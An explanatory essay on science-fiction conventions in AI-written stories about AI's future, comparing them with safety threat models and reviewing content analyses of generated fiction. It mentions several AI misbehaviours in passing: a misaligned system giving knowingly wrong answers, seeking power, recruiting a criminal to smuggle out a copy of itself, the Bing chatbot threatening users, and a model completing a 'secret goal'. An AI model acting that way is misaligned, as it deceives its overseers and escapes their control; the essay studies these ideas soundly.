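# Science-fiction conventions in stories that language models write about the future of AI

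## The four conventions and the technical accounts they are compared with

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, so it can write fiction on request. Its stories about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) may follow plots that were already familiar in science fiction decades ago. Critics call a reusable plot, character or scene a convention, or trope. Four conventions recur in discussions of AI: the machine that suddenly wakes up, the robot uprising, the machine villain with human feelings, and the lone hero who stops it. No known study has counted all four in stories that language models write.

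AI safety researchers have their own accounts of how AI could do harm, and the public often sees those accounts presented with imagery from fiction. Many British news outlets prefer to illustrate articles on AI safety with a picture of the Terminator, according to the Royal Society's 2018 report *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, written with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence.

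The author made up the plot below to illustrate all four conventions at once. It is not evidence of what any model writes.

> In 2041 a network called Meridian runs the world's ports and warehouses. At 3:14 one morning it becomes aware of itself and asks a night technician why it has to obey. Within a week every loading robot and delivery drone has turned on the people nearby. Meridian appears on every screen to announce that it has been a slave and despises its owners. Dana Holt, an engineer the company fired for warning about the system, crosses the burning city, climbs into the core and tears out the main processor, and the machines stop all over the world.

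### The conventions and their ancestors

In the **sudden awakening**, a machine without a mind or will acquires one at a particular moment, usually without anyone having planned it, and behaves differently from then on. The story must include a scene where this happens, like the one at 3:14 in the morning above. A system that grows more capable over several years does not qualify, and neither does a robot that is conscious from page one. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry on AI describes a "waking up" trope and ties it to the idea that a mind emerges once a data-processing system becomes complex enough. In Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966), people keep upgrading a computer and giving it more tasks until one day it is a character named Mike. Arthur C. Clarke wrote about the world's telephone network waking up in the same way. According to the entry, most writers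 would not call a machine AI unless it was self-aware. Technical usage does not require self-awareness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review that more than 100 experts helped to write, defines general-purpose AI by the variety of tasks it can perform.

In a **robot uprising**, machines act together and use open force to kill, rule or replace people. A single faulty robot is not an uprising, nor is a computer that gradually ends up in control without force. Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) is usually named as the ancestor of these stories, although its creature is made of flesh. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the robots and the word itself. Ploughshares' *The Evolution of Artificial Life in Science Fiction* credits the play with the familiar plot, in which people build robots to serve them and the robots rebel, and with the familiar motive of resentment at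 serving an inferior species. Literary Hub's *It's Been 100 Years and the Robots Still Haven't Taken Over* recounts that Čapek's robots win and kill every human except one, whom they spare so that he can rediscover the formula for making more of them. The MIT Press Reader's *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word 'Robot'* notes that people were doomed before the revolt because they had lost the ability to reproduce in a mechanized world, so the play also includes a slow harm that the robots did not plan.

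A **humanlike machine villain** has human motives, but it doesn't need a human body. The convention is present if a person could take the machine's place and the revenge, pride or contempt would still make complete sense. Radius, who leads the revolt in *R.U.R.*, declares "I want to be master." HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), has little more than a voice and a red lens, yet the encyclopedia article *Fiction, Computers in* describes it as "psychotic", a word for a human illness. The same article describes a 1967 Harlan Ellison story in which military supercomputers merge, kill all but five people, and keep those five alive to torture forever.

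The Royal Society's report gives three explanations for this habit. People model anything intelligent on themselves, they imagine machines doing human jobs, and film and television need bodies and human drama. In TechRadar's *Science fiction sold us “good” AI*, Beth Singler, who studies religion and AI at the University of Zurich, adds a fourth, that a fictional AI has to be able to talk to the other characters. All four explanations are about audiences and plots, so they would hold however real AI systems work.

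In the **lone-hero rescue**, one person's act ends the danger for everyone. The act prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise happen, and it leaves nothing more to fix. In *2001*, the astronaut Dave Bowman, the last of his crew, disconnects HAL by hand. In *The Terminator* (1984), humanity's survival depends on one woman, Sarah Connor, whose unborn son will lead the human resistance. Fiction treats the invention of AI similarly. The novelist L. R. Lam remarks in the TechRadar article that writers tend to show a single inventor, when science is far more collaborative.

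The four conventions often appear together, but a story can use some without the others. *R.U.R.* has an uprising but no rescue. Heinlein's Mike becomes conscious and makes friends. Anyone who counts conventions in generated stories (stories that a model writes from a prompt, with no human rewriting) therefore has to score each one separately.

### Hopes, fears and friendly machines

Human fiction about AI is much wider than these four plots. Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, surveyed 300 fictional and non-fictional works and sorted what they found into four pairs, each made of a hope and the fear that shadows it:

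| Hope | Fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: losing one's identity |
| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant |
| Gratification: AI fulfils one's desires | Alienation: people become redundant to each other |
| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: AI turns against us |

Control determines whether a story shows the hope or the fear in a pair. In a Cambridge lecture, Dihal explains that the two are hard to separate because a machine able to fulfil these hopes would need humanlike qualities, which would also leave it free to refuse. Only one of the four fears is an uprising, and the other three can come true even if machines never disobey anyone. The table doesn't include the hero because it lists what people want and dread from machines, without specifying who deals with the result.

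Stories about friendly machines are older than science fiction. The earliest known story of something like AI, in the *Iliad*, is about golden attendants who faithfully serve the god Hephaestus. Later examples include C-3PO, the translator in *Star Wars*, and the benevolent Minds that govern society in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels. In Japanese fiction the machine is more often a friend or a tool, and the Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018) contrasts Doraemon, a robot cat, with the Terminator. Friendly machines also appeared in the American pulp magazines. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Computers* entry finds that the magazines' early artificial brains tended to go mad and attack their creators, but it also describes a 1935 John W. Campbell story in which a kindly machine leaves humanity because it fears making people idle.

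Isaac Asimov thought the hostile version so dominant that he named the fear behind it the "Frankenstein Complex". He may have exaggerated, since The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction finds little evidence of such a complex in the robot stories of around 1940, when his own began to appear. It cites two stories, from 1940 and 1941, in which robots sacrifice themselves for others.

The Royal Society's report gives two reasons why frightening machines come to mind first. Storytelling favours conflict, because a perfect world where nothing goes wrong makes a dull story, and film financiers favour whatever sold last time. This is the considered view of participants in four workshops on the English-speaking West, not the result of a count. Survey evidence does show that the public leans towards worry. When Cave, Coughlan and Dihal (2019), in *Scary Robots*, presented eight narratives about AI to members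 of the public, only those about AI making life easier and AI extending life drew more excitement than concern. Human-written text includes devoted servants and romances as well as revolts, so the existence of revolt stories is not enough to predict which plot a language model will produce.

### What a threat model is for

A threat model is an explicit account of what would cause some harm, the steps leading to it, and the conditions under which each step leads to the next. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, divides threat models into two parts in his slides, *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*. A development model explains how people come to build a powerful AI system, and a risk model explains how that system leads to catastrophe. Both parts must be about the same kind of system. The Meridian plot has no development model, because it doesn't explain how the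 network that wakes came to be built.

Developers use threat models to decide what to test. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) is Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from AI. Its threat models cover what a system can do, who might abuse it and what that person would do with it. They are meant to describe realistically the most plausible routes to harm and the expected damage. For example, if one route involves a model breaking into a power company's computers, the developer can measure that skill in each new model and prepare safeguards before a model is good enough at it to be dangerous.

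A threat model can do without science-fiction conventions. In *Clarifying AI X-risk*, Kenton, Shah and colleagues (2022) reviewed published threat models for existential risk and described the one they found most plausible. In that model, training leaves a system with a goal nobody intended, and the system seeks power because power helps it reach that goal. No step requires the system to become conscious or hold a grudge. The group considered how misaligned AI would most likely cause an existential catastrophe if it did cause one, but did not address how probable such a catastrophe is.

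The threat models in this literature are arguments that may be mistaken, so a story that departs from one is not necessarily wrong. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) argues that warnings of human extinction are mostly vague, and that few explain step by step how today's systems could become that dangerous. Shah concedes in his slides that the field does not yet have compelling examples of the two-part models he asks for.

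Stories and threat models also have to meet different demands. A story has to hold a reader's attention, which it can do even if its events have an impossible cause. Each convention helps hold that attention. The awakening gives the trouble a starting time, the uprising makes it visible, the villain can argue back, and the hero supplies an ending. A threat model can be dull, but someone must be able to check its steps and find a place to interrupt them, and one missing step can ruin it. The Royal Society worries about readers who bring the priorities of stories to threat models. It warns in its report that too much attention to humanoid robots could crowd out problems such as biased automated decisions and fragile digital infrastructure, which are harder to turn into a compelling story.

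### Misuse, misalignment and structural risk

Shah, Irpan and colleagues sort the routes to harm largely by who, if anyone, has bad intent. In **misuse**, a person does, such as a hacker who gets an AI system to help attack critical infrastructure against the wishes of the company that built it. In **misalignment**, the AI system knowingly acts against its developer's intent, such as by giving confident answers that pass human checks even though it has information showing they are wrong. **Structural risks** come from interactions among many people, organizations or AI systems, where correcting any one of them would not have prevented the harm. They put **mistakes** in a separate category, such as when an AI agent overloads a power line because it does not know the line needs repair.

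The paper's definition of misalignment covers a bias that a model picked up in training and a model whose training taught it that some harmful act is good. These cases are much milder than the villainy suggested by the word "knowingly" and by the paper's overview diagram, where the AI is labeled "an adversary". People commonly use "misalignment" more broadly still, for any AI system that pursues something other than what its developers or users intended.

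The difference between misuse and misalignment matters in practice because reducing the risk of one can increase the risk of the other. A perfectly obedient Meridian, for example, would also obey anyone who seized control of it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current techniques for making AI follow human goals plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse.

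Structural risk is the least like a story. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) argues for the concept by objecting that discussions of misuse and accidents tend to stop at the last link in a causal chain. Its best example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. The engineers were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit, and better software alone would not have removed either pressure.

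Real cases can combine these kinds of risk. Shah, Irpan and colleagues imagine a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to smuggle out a copy of it, which involves both misalignment and misuse. Classifications also differ. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It places loss of control under malfunctions, and its systemic risks, such as the effect on jobs, only partly overlap with structural risks. Under any of these schemes, the Meridian plot is mostly a misalignment story told with science-fiction conventions. Its one structural detail is that the company fires an engineer for raising the alarm, and the company plays no further part once the robots attack.

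### Open and cued prompts

Attributing a convention to a model requires first checking what the user asked for. An open prompt, such as "Write a story about the future of AI," names the subject and leaves the plot, genre and villain to the model. A cued prompt, such as "Write a sci-fi thriller about a rogue AI," already suggests a convention. Only open prompts can reveal a model's default, meaning what it writes when the choice is left to it.

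Two models could differ widely in how often they write an uprising when given an open prompt, say nine times in ten and one time in a hundred. If asked for a rogue-AI thriller, both would still include a rogue AI nearly every time, because the prompt requires one. Those stories would not reveal the difference in the models' defaults. Stories posted online without their prompts have the same problem, since a reader cannot tell whether the robots came from the model or the user's prompt.

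Few prompts are wholly open, and the same prompt can cue one feature of a story while leaving another open. In *Experimental narratives*, Beguš (2023) asked crowdworkers and two OpenAI models to continue a story in which a human creates an artificial human and then either the creator or somebody else falls in love with it. She designed the wording to be "as general as possible", and it leaves gender, setting and ending open, but it specifies an artificial human and a romance. Love in the resulting stories is therefore not evidence of a tendency to write love stories, but the gender that a model gives the inventor can be evidence of a default.

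A request for a rogue-AI thriller cannot show that a model favours rogue AIs, but if it does not mention how the story ends, it can still show how often the model uses a lone hero in thrillers. Cues can also appear outside the request, in an assigned role or in earlier turns of the conversation. Beguš notes that stories generated in the same chat may come out differently, because each generation depends on the one before. A fair test of defaults requires starting a new conversation for each story and publishing the full prompt with the stories.

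## How a language model arrives at a stock plot

When someone opens a new conversation with an AI assistant and types "Write a story about the future of AI", the prompt names no plot, so the plot has to come from the model's training and from chance. Science fiction is an obvious source, because models learn from a great deal of fiction. Later stages of training can then steer the story towards a much quieter plot than a robot uprising.

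### What the model learned from fiction

A language model learns to predict text during pre-training, the first stage of its training. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (Roland and So, 2026) illustrates this with the opening of *Moby-Dick*. An older kind of program would count how often "me" follows "Call" and how often "Ishmael" follows "Call me", then turn the counts into probabilities. A modern model estimates the probabilities with a neural network, so it can handle sequences that never occurred in its training text and use far more of the preceding words. If a story has already mentioned a laboratory, a night shift and a computer that asks odd questions, all of these details affect the model's prediction of the next word.

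Novels have been part of the training text since the first GPT model, which was trained on about 7,000 of them, in popular genres such as romance and fantasy. Roland and So also cite Alex Reisner's finding in *The Atlantic* that about a third of the roughly 170,000 books used to train Meta's LLaMA model were fiction. Neither figure measures how many of the books are about AI or how many of those contain a revolt.

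A language model writes stories from what it has learned about which words and ideas tend to occur together, not from a list of plots. *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (Rettberg and Wigers, 2025) contrasts this with older story generators, whose programmers wrote explicit rules for ordering events, and uses the word "fjord" as an example. A model that learned mostly from American text will connect "fjord" with Norway and water, but probably also with Disney's *Frozen* and cruise holidays, whereas one that learned from a local Norwegian newspaper might connect it with ferries and fishing. The word "AI" presumably works the same way. Writing about AI includes stories about computers that become self-aware and start killing people, but also research papers, product reviews and complaints about chatbots.

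### What fictional machines do

*SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) gives a rough picture of the machines in this fiction. The researchers wanted to know whether current models would make better decisions than fictional robots, so they asked a language model to list works in which a robot or AI makes an ethical or unethical decision. The final list had 824 films, television series, novels and science books. For each work, the model recalled the moments of decision, described the situation and what the machine did, and made up better and worse alternatives. This produced 9,056 questions with 53,384 possible answers.

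Three people rated the answers to 51 of the questions, which came from six works: *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *R.U.R.*, *The Terminator*, *WALL-E*, Isaac Asimov's story *Runaround* and Nick Bostrom's non-fiction book *Superintelligence*. Where all three raters agreed, the machine's actual decision was acceptable only 21.2% of the time, while random choices would have matched the raters about half the time. Three of the six works are famous for machines that kill people, so the figure cannot be generalized to all 824 works or to science fiction as a whole.

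The method also relied on the model's memory, because the researchers never gave it the original books and scripts, and the model got some of them wrong. In *The Terminator*, the defence network Skynet attacks because it sees people as a threat to itself, but in the model's version, Skynet launches its missiles to preserve life on the planet. Sermanet and colleagues accept such errors because a slightly wrong dilemma still tests a decision. A model that writes a new story relies on the same imperfect memory of old ones.

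An automatic analysis of 13,058 moments from 783 works sorted the machines' bad decisions by cause. The most common cause was misinterpreted instructions (14.8%), followed by cold calculation of the greater good (14.6%). Self-preservation accounted for 5.1%. Revenge is not among the ten most common causes, even though *R.U.R.* is in the collection, which suggests that the categories reflect how a model summarises plots as well as what happens in them.

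The model in these tests, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, agreed with the raters on 79.4% of answers without any added rules. It could therefore recall Skynet's decision and usually recognise that kind of decision as bad. A model can still put the decision in a story, because plots often depend on bad decisions.

### The character who answers

A language model that has only been pre-trained, called a base model, just continues text. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe how a developer can make it act as an assistant by preceding the conversation with a short script that introduces a helpful AI and shows it answering a few questions. The most plausible continuation is then what that AI would reply. Shanahan and colleagues call this role-play, a term that lets people describe a model's behaviour in everyday words without assuming that it has beliefs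 or wishes of its own.

The role a model plays can change during a conversation, because everything the user types becomes part of the script. In February 2023, users of Microsoft's Bing chatbot reported that it had threatened them or professed love for them. Shanahan and colleagues trace such episodes to characters in the training text. Fiction is full of love triangles and of AI systems that attack people to protect themselves, so the right prompts will lead a model to play the rejected lover or the hostile AI. Shanahan and colleagues warn that a model with access to email or a bank account could do real damage while playing the hostile AI. Whether training on such stories changes how models behave is a separate, experimental question.

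In response to our open prompt, the assistant plays an author, not a rogue AI. Any rogue AI is a character in the story, so a polite assistant can write a murderous one, just as a mild-mannered novelist can.

Shanahan and colleagues add that a model doesn't settle on one character in advance. They compare it to a player in a game of 20 questions who never picks an object and just gives answers that fit the earlier ones. If the user regenerates the final answer, the model may name a different object that fits just as well. In the same way, a story can open with a paragraph about a new computer that may still turn out to be a friend, a tyrant or an ordinary office machine, and regenerating the second paragraph can change which. A model that drafts a hidden plan first may settle on a plot earlier, but it also writes that plan word by word.

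The 2023 account covers base models, and Shanahan and colleagues said it was unclear how further training would affect it. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) extends the idea to finished assistants. In their view, pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters, including fictional AIs, and post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. In one example, they asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other assistants, and they wrote the start of its private reasoning themselves, an unfinished sentence about not revealing its secret goal. The model completed the sentence with "making paperclips", the goal of the runaway AI in a well-known thought experiment. Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that Claude's post-training rewarded an interest in paperclips. The more likely source is text about dangerous AI.

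The example also shows how much a cue can influence what a model writes. The researchers supplied the idea of a secret goal, and the model only had to choose the goal. Our open prompt contains no cue that specific, though the words "story", "future" and "AI" together already suggest science fiction. Marks and colleagues are unsure how fully their account explains assistants' behaviour, and Anthropic's summary of the persona selection model raises the possibility that longer post-training will make future systems less like characters.

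### One word at a time

To write the story, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. The software draws one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Shanahan and colleagues picture this as a tree in which every word is a fork and the finished story is one path. Early words matter most because they rule out whole branches. For example, a story that begins with an alarm in a server room is unlikely to become a romance.

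The drawing can favour common plots even more than the training text does. In this made-up example, a model chooses directly among four plots. Squaring each probability and then dividing by the total of the squares, 0.30, so that the results again add up to one, gives the last column:

| Plot | Original probability | Squared | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot uprising | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| Helpful machine | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
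| Romance | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Quiet town adapts to AI | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

Squaring the probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1 raises the expected number of uprisings in 100 stories from 40 to about 53 and lowers the number of quiet towns from 10 to about 3. Many systems have a setting called temperature, and lowering it from 1 to 0.5 makes the same change to the probabilities of the next word.

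The table only illustrates how a common plot can gain share. Real sampling acts on words, not plots, so a common plot can also lose share. Suppose 60% of a model's stories are uprisings, which begin with one of six words, each with a probability of 0.10. The other 40% are quiet stories, which all begin with a seventh word. Squaring these probabilities gives the six uprising openings a total of 0.06 and the quiet opening 0.16. After rescaling, about 73% of the stories are quiet, because their opening was more predictable even though uprisings were more common.

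### What post-training favours

In post-training, developers adjust the model towards the answers they want. They often have people compare pairs of answers, then train the model to produce more of the kind those people prefer. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that raters systematically favour familiar text. They call this typicality bias and argue that it is a major reason why models lose variety. Like the squaring in the table, this bias would make familiar answers more likely and unusual ones less likely.

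The stage of training seems to affect how varied a model's output is. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which variety survived when a model learned to imitate sample answers but declined when it learned from preferences. However, according to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), some combinations of model and dataset produce output more varied than the human text it is meant to match.

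Stories generated by language models repeat each other. *Echoes in AI* (2025) compared stories by GPT-4 and LLaMA-3 with human ones and found that plot elements from one model's stories kept recurring in further generated continuations, even those by the other model, while plot elements from the human stories rarely did.

For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four current models, using prompts such as "Write a story." Of these stories, 88.3% contained at least one of just 11 words. Lighthouses appeared in about half of the stories, and a character called Elias in about a quarter. A taste for the familiar does not easily explain these results, because "Elias" was about 900 times as frequent in the generated stories as in a collection of recent English novels.

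Hamilton and Mimno then searched the training data of OLMo 3, an open model whose developer publishes its data. The 11 words were rare in the pre-training text. In post-training, only 3,053 of 78,958 stories (about 4%) contained any of them. The share rose from 3.0% in the sample answers that the model learned to imitate to 8.0% in the preference data and 10.9% in the final reinforcement-learning stage. Many of the other stories were fan fiction or had adult content. Hamilton and Mimno suspect that models learn to avoid copyrighted characters and sexual material, which would leave the lighthouse keeper as a safe choice, but they have not tested this.

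Whatever the cause, a pattern can dominate the output without being common in the training text. For example, if post-training made the quiet-town plot in the table nine times as likely relative to the other three, its probability would rise from 0.10 to 0.50, and the probability of the uprising plot would fall from 0.40 to 0.22.

### Rebellions in the training text, festivals in the output

Rettberg and Wigers found a plot of the quiet kind across a large set of stories. They gave OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini the prompt "Write a 1500 word potential American story", then replaced "American" with the adjective for each of 235 other countries and territories. They generated 50 stories for each adjective, 11,800 in all, and another 50 with no nationality in the prompt. They included the word "potential" because without it the model had often summarised existing novels.

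Most of the American stories have the same plot. A woman comes home to her small town after stressful years in the city and learns that the town is losing its people or its history. She organises a community event, the town revives, and she stays. Of the 50 American stories, 23 have titles beginning "The Last Train". The Norwegian stories add fjords and forest spirits, but the heroine usually saves her village in a similar way. Twenty of the 50 Norwegian stories are called "The Whispering Pines". Across countries, the stories contain almost no romance and play down conflict.

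The Palestinian stories are the most useful comparison for stories about AI, because their subject is hard to write about without violence. The words "attack", "gun" and "kill" do not appear in them. In one, soldiers force villagers into a refugee camp, and the villagers hold meetings and paint murals until a peace agreement lets them go home. Rettberg and Wigers suspect that the developer filtered violent material from the training text and trained the model to avoid it, and that a model that generates statistically typical text tends to leave out extremes anyway.

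The study covers one small model, which wrote all the stories in January and February 2025. Rettberg and Wigers counted words across the whole collection but closely read only the stories from four countries and samples from others. They also ask whether their prompt caused some of the sameness. A request for a national story may well lead a model to write about heritage and village festivals, but a request for a story about AI would not.

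In *How LLMs Build Fictional Worlds*, Rohrbacher, Nieth and colleagues (2026) studied setting instead of plot. They gave four models the first sentence and genre of older works of fiction, 1,000 in English and 1,000 in German, and had each model write a four-chapter story from each. They used a program to classify every sentence in the 8,000 stories and in the human originals. The categories include places that characters move through and use, and places that mainly create a mood.

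The models devoted far more sentences to mood than the human authors did. In the first 15 sentences of the English stories, the share was about 47% for GPT 4.1 and 19% for the human authors. In the novel *McTeague*, for example, Frank Norris sends his hero from a restaurant to a saloon and back to his office. GPT 4.1's version starts from the same sentence but keeps him at the table, under a sullen sky with distant thunder. The gap was smaller in German, where most of the models wrote no more about mood than the human authors did over the whole text. The English originals date from 1800 to 1920, so a comparison with recent fiction could turn out differently. Rohrbacher and colleagues suggest post-training as a plausible cause, since raters may reward atmospheric prose, but they did not compare models before and after post-training.

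This study is evidence that models share habits of style. An atmospheric detail such as distant thunder can introduce a robot uprising as easily as a village festival, so its presence doesn't show that models tend to write peaceful plots. Only the study by Rettberg and Wigers shows that tendency.

An open prompt about the future of AI therefore exposes a model to two opposing influences. The word "AI" makes the rebellions in the training text more relevant, while post-training may favour reconciliation. A story could reflect both, for instance if a machine threatens to revolt and an engineer persuades it not to. None of these studies of sameness asked for stories about AI, so they cannot show which influence is stronger. Beguš's experiment, which involved stories about artificial humans, comes closer.

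## What content analyses have counted

Beguš's experiment is the closest known test of what language models write about AI. She gave people and models the same opening sentences and compared how they continued. Part of her study is a content analysis, which sorts many texts into fixed categories and counts them. She gives exact figures for some features, such as the characters' gender. For most themes she relied on her own reading and gives few numbers, so her conclusions about plot are less certain.

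### Love stories about artificial humans

Beguš's two prompts differ in whether the artificial human's creator or somebody else falls in love with it. The plot is a version of the Pygmalion myth, in which a sculptor falls in love with his statue. Films such as *Her* and *Ex Machina* have made the plot familiar to people who have never heard of Pygmalion.

In June 2019, 250 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, each wrote a story of roughly 150 to 500 words. Half of them saw each prompt. All were American, and their median age was 33. Beguš wanted ordinary writers, and she told Jason Pohl of the University of California, Berkeley, that she "was interested in that averageness". The early date is useful because the workers could not yet ask a chatbot to write for them. However, eight people sent in comments instead of fiction, and 11 responses contained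 material copied from websites.

In March 2023, Beguš gave the same prompts to two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and collected 40 stories from each. In May 2024 she added 50 stories from Llama 3 70B, a model that Meta lets anyone download.

The OpenAI models kept writing nearly the same story. It opens with "Once upon a time" in an invented city of the future, where a "brilliant scientist" or "innovator" builds a humanoid that nobody can tell from a real person. The scientist or a friend falls in love with it, and the couple continue the relationship although other people disapprove. The last paragraph draws a moral, often that "love knows no boundaries". Most of the stories treat the romance as a sign of progress, and few end with the relationship failing. Llama 3's stories were almost indistinguishable from GPT-4's, including their favourable view of technology, so the plot was not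 specific to one company's models. The romantic subject is probably not the only reason for the closing morals, since *StoryScope* (2026), which compares human and AI fiction on other subjects, rates the AI stories about 20% higher than the human ones for explicit moralising.

When a prompt leaves the creator's gender open, a model can choose very differently from human writers. About 10% of the crowdworkers' stories had a female creator, compared with 21 of GPT-4's 40. None of the 40 stories that Llama 3 wrote with default settings had a male creator. Beguš infers that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to be more egalitarian than the fiction it learned from. If so, post-training can override a very old convention of Pygmalion stories, in which the creator is nearly always a man.

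The stories written by people cover a wider range of subjects. Beguš found loneliness, grief and violence as themes only in this set. Twenty-five of the stories are about loneliness and 11 are about grief, such as one in which a man builds a copy of a woman who died in a fire. Some contain violence by or against humanoids, and one includes a war with robots. Beguš's list of common endings includes the artificial human killing its creator, but she does not say how often that happens.

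The models' training data included the violent stories. In July 2023, Beguš gave the OpenAI models short passages with a character's name removed and asked them to fill it in. She concluded that they had memorised every film and television script she tried, including *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The crowdworkers mostly named gentler influences. Ten mentioned *Her*, eight mentioned *Ex Machina*, and one mentioned *The Terminator*.

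A theme's absence from the generated stories is stronger evidence of a difference when the theme was common in the human stories. Loneliness was a theme in 10% of the human stories. If the models had written about it equally often, the chance of finding none in 80 stories would be 0.9^80, or about 0.02%, so the difference is almost certainly real. But Beguš mentions only one human story about a robot war. If people write about such a war once in 250 stories, a set of 80 human stories would have none about 73% of the time. The absence of robot wars from the generated stories therefore does not show that the models were less likely than the crowdworkers to write about them.

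Both calculations assume that the stories are independent, which is not quite true. Beguš generated the first ten stories for each prompt in separate chats in one browser window, and one of GPT-4's stories continued the previous one with the same characters. She also did the research alone and does not report that a second reader checked her themes.

The romance in the prompt is a larger problem for anyone interested in AI's future, because the prompt asks for a love story, which has less need for a revolt. Beguš wrote the prompt for people in 2019 and notes that such generic prompts tend to get generic results from models. When she told GPT-4 that it was a fiction writer and raised its temperature slightly, one story opened with a geneticist whom the world accuses of "playing god". The tone was darker, but the structure stayed the same.

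The models are also old. The results describe what three models did with a romance prompt in 2023 and 2024, and the models people use in late 2026 may behave differently. By May 2024, GPT-4 was already writing more dialogue, sometimes choosing a real setting such as San Francisco, and sometimes giving advice on how to write the story instead of writing it.

### Fables by three personas

In *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans*, Milička and Bednářová (2026) describe a much larger collection that is closer to the subject of humans and AI living together. They generated its 4,536 texts with 12 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. In the prompt, a user says their child would like a very long fairy tale about two animals and asks for one that is a "hidden metaphor" for some topic.

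They varied three things besides the model:

- **The animals.** An octopus, a whale, a duck, a shark, a turtle, a seagull and a hedgehog make 21 possible pairs.
- **The topic.** The six topics are a human–AI coexistence, the same thing worded as "AI-human", the ideal relationship between two AIs, the ideal relationship between two humans, the model's own situation, and anything the model thinks important for the child.
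- **The persona, or character the model speaks as.** Sydney was the codename of the Bing chatbot that threatened users in 2023. One third of the texts come from models with no assigned role, one third from models that received Microsoft's original instructions for Sydney, and one third from models that were told only "You are Sydney."

There are 4,536 texts, one for each combination of 12 models, three personas, six topics and 21 pairs. The short instruction works because people wrote so much about Sydney in 2023 that later models learned about the character in training. Comparing the two Sydneys could show whether a model's behaviour depends on the original instructions or on the character's reputation.

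The two topics about coexistence account for 1,512 of the texts, or 504 for each persona. A researcher could check each of these for a conflict between the human character and the AI character, then record who started it and whether it ended through force, a rescue or a conversation. Comparing personas would show whether a model writes more hostile fables as Sydney than it does by default. The choice of animals could not make one persona look more violent than another, because every model and persona had to write about the same 21 pairs.

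The fables would be much weaker evidence of what models write by default about AI's future, because a fairy tale for a child calls for a gentle ending and the word "coexistence" already suggests that the two sides get along. The wording also undermines an otherwise useful comparison between fables about humans and AI and fables about two humans. The prompt for two humans asks for their *ideal* relationship, so those fables might contain less conflict for that reason alone.

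It can also be hard to tell which animal represents the AI. Milička and Bednářová noticed that when a story includes an octopus, the models tend to make it the AI, sometimes naming it Loom. They did not count how often this happens, and they do not settle whether readers can tell from a fable alone that it is about AI. Models with Microsoft's original instructions often explain the hidden message at the end. This would help a researcher interpret only those texts, so conflict between humans and AI could look more common under that persona merely because it is easier to recognise.

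Some of the texts are refusals rather than fables. Claude 3 Opus refused 59 of the 126 requests it received with the original Sydney instructions, and GPT-4o refused 25 of its 126. Counting these refusals as stories without conflict would overstate how often both models wrote such stories.

Milička and Bednářová (2025), in *AI Sydney Corpus*, released the texts for others to study. Their paper ends with a list of open questions, including whether the fables show conflicts between AI and humans and how the characters resolve them. No known later study has answered this question.

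### The count that is missing

Beguš did not count sudden awakenings, robot uprisings, humanlike machine villains or lone-hero rescues, and neither did Milička and Bednářová. No known study has counted all four in stories that models wrote from an open prompt about the future of AI. We therefore don't know whether a robot uprising appears in half of such stories or in one in a thousand, and a few striking examples would not settle it.

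Studies of general fiction can't show how often language models use science-fiction conventions in stories about the future of AI. For example, *StoryScope* finds that the protagonist brings about the resolution in 69% of AI-written stories, a higher share than in human ones. That figure would include stories in which the protagonist repairs her marriage as well as those in which she saves people from a machine.

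### Designing a sound count

The missing study would not be hard to run. Researchers should use several wordings of the same open request, such as "Write a story about the future of AI" and "Tell me a story about artificial intelligence in the years ahead", because a single wording can have odd effects. They should request each story in a new conversation. They should also collect some stories from a cued prompt, such as a request for a rogue-AI thriller, to get plenty of uprisings and villains to test the scoring on.

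Researchers also need to record exactly which model wrote each story and with what settings. Milička and Bednářová criticise the many studies that rely on the ChatGPT website, where the model's version and hidden instructions may be unknown. Their own paper has errors in its list of models. It names only 11 of the 12, leaving out Claude 4 Opus, whose stories are in the released files, and it gives the name Gemini 2.5 Pro next to a version code for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

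#### A human baseline

The share of models' stories that use a convention is easier to interpret alongside the share of people's stories that do. An AI awakening in 30% of a model's stories would suggest a habit peculiar to the model if people wrote one in 5% of theirs, but an ordinary human habit if people also wrote one in 30%. The people should answer the same prompts, because published novels and films also reflect what editors and studios choose to pay for.

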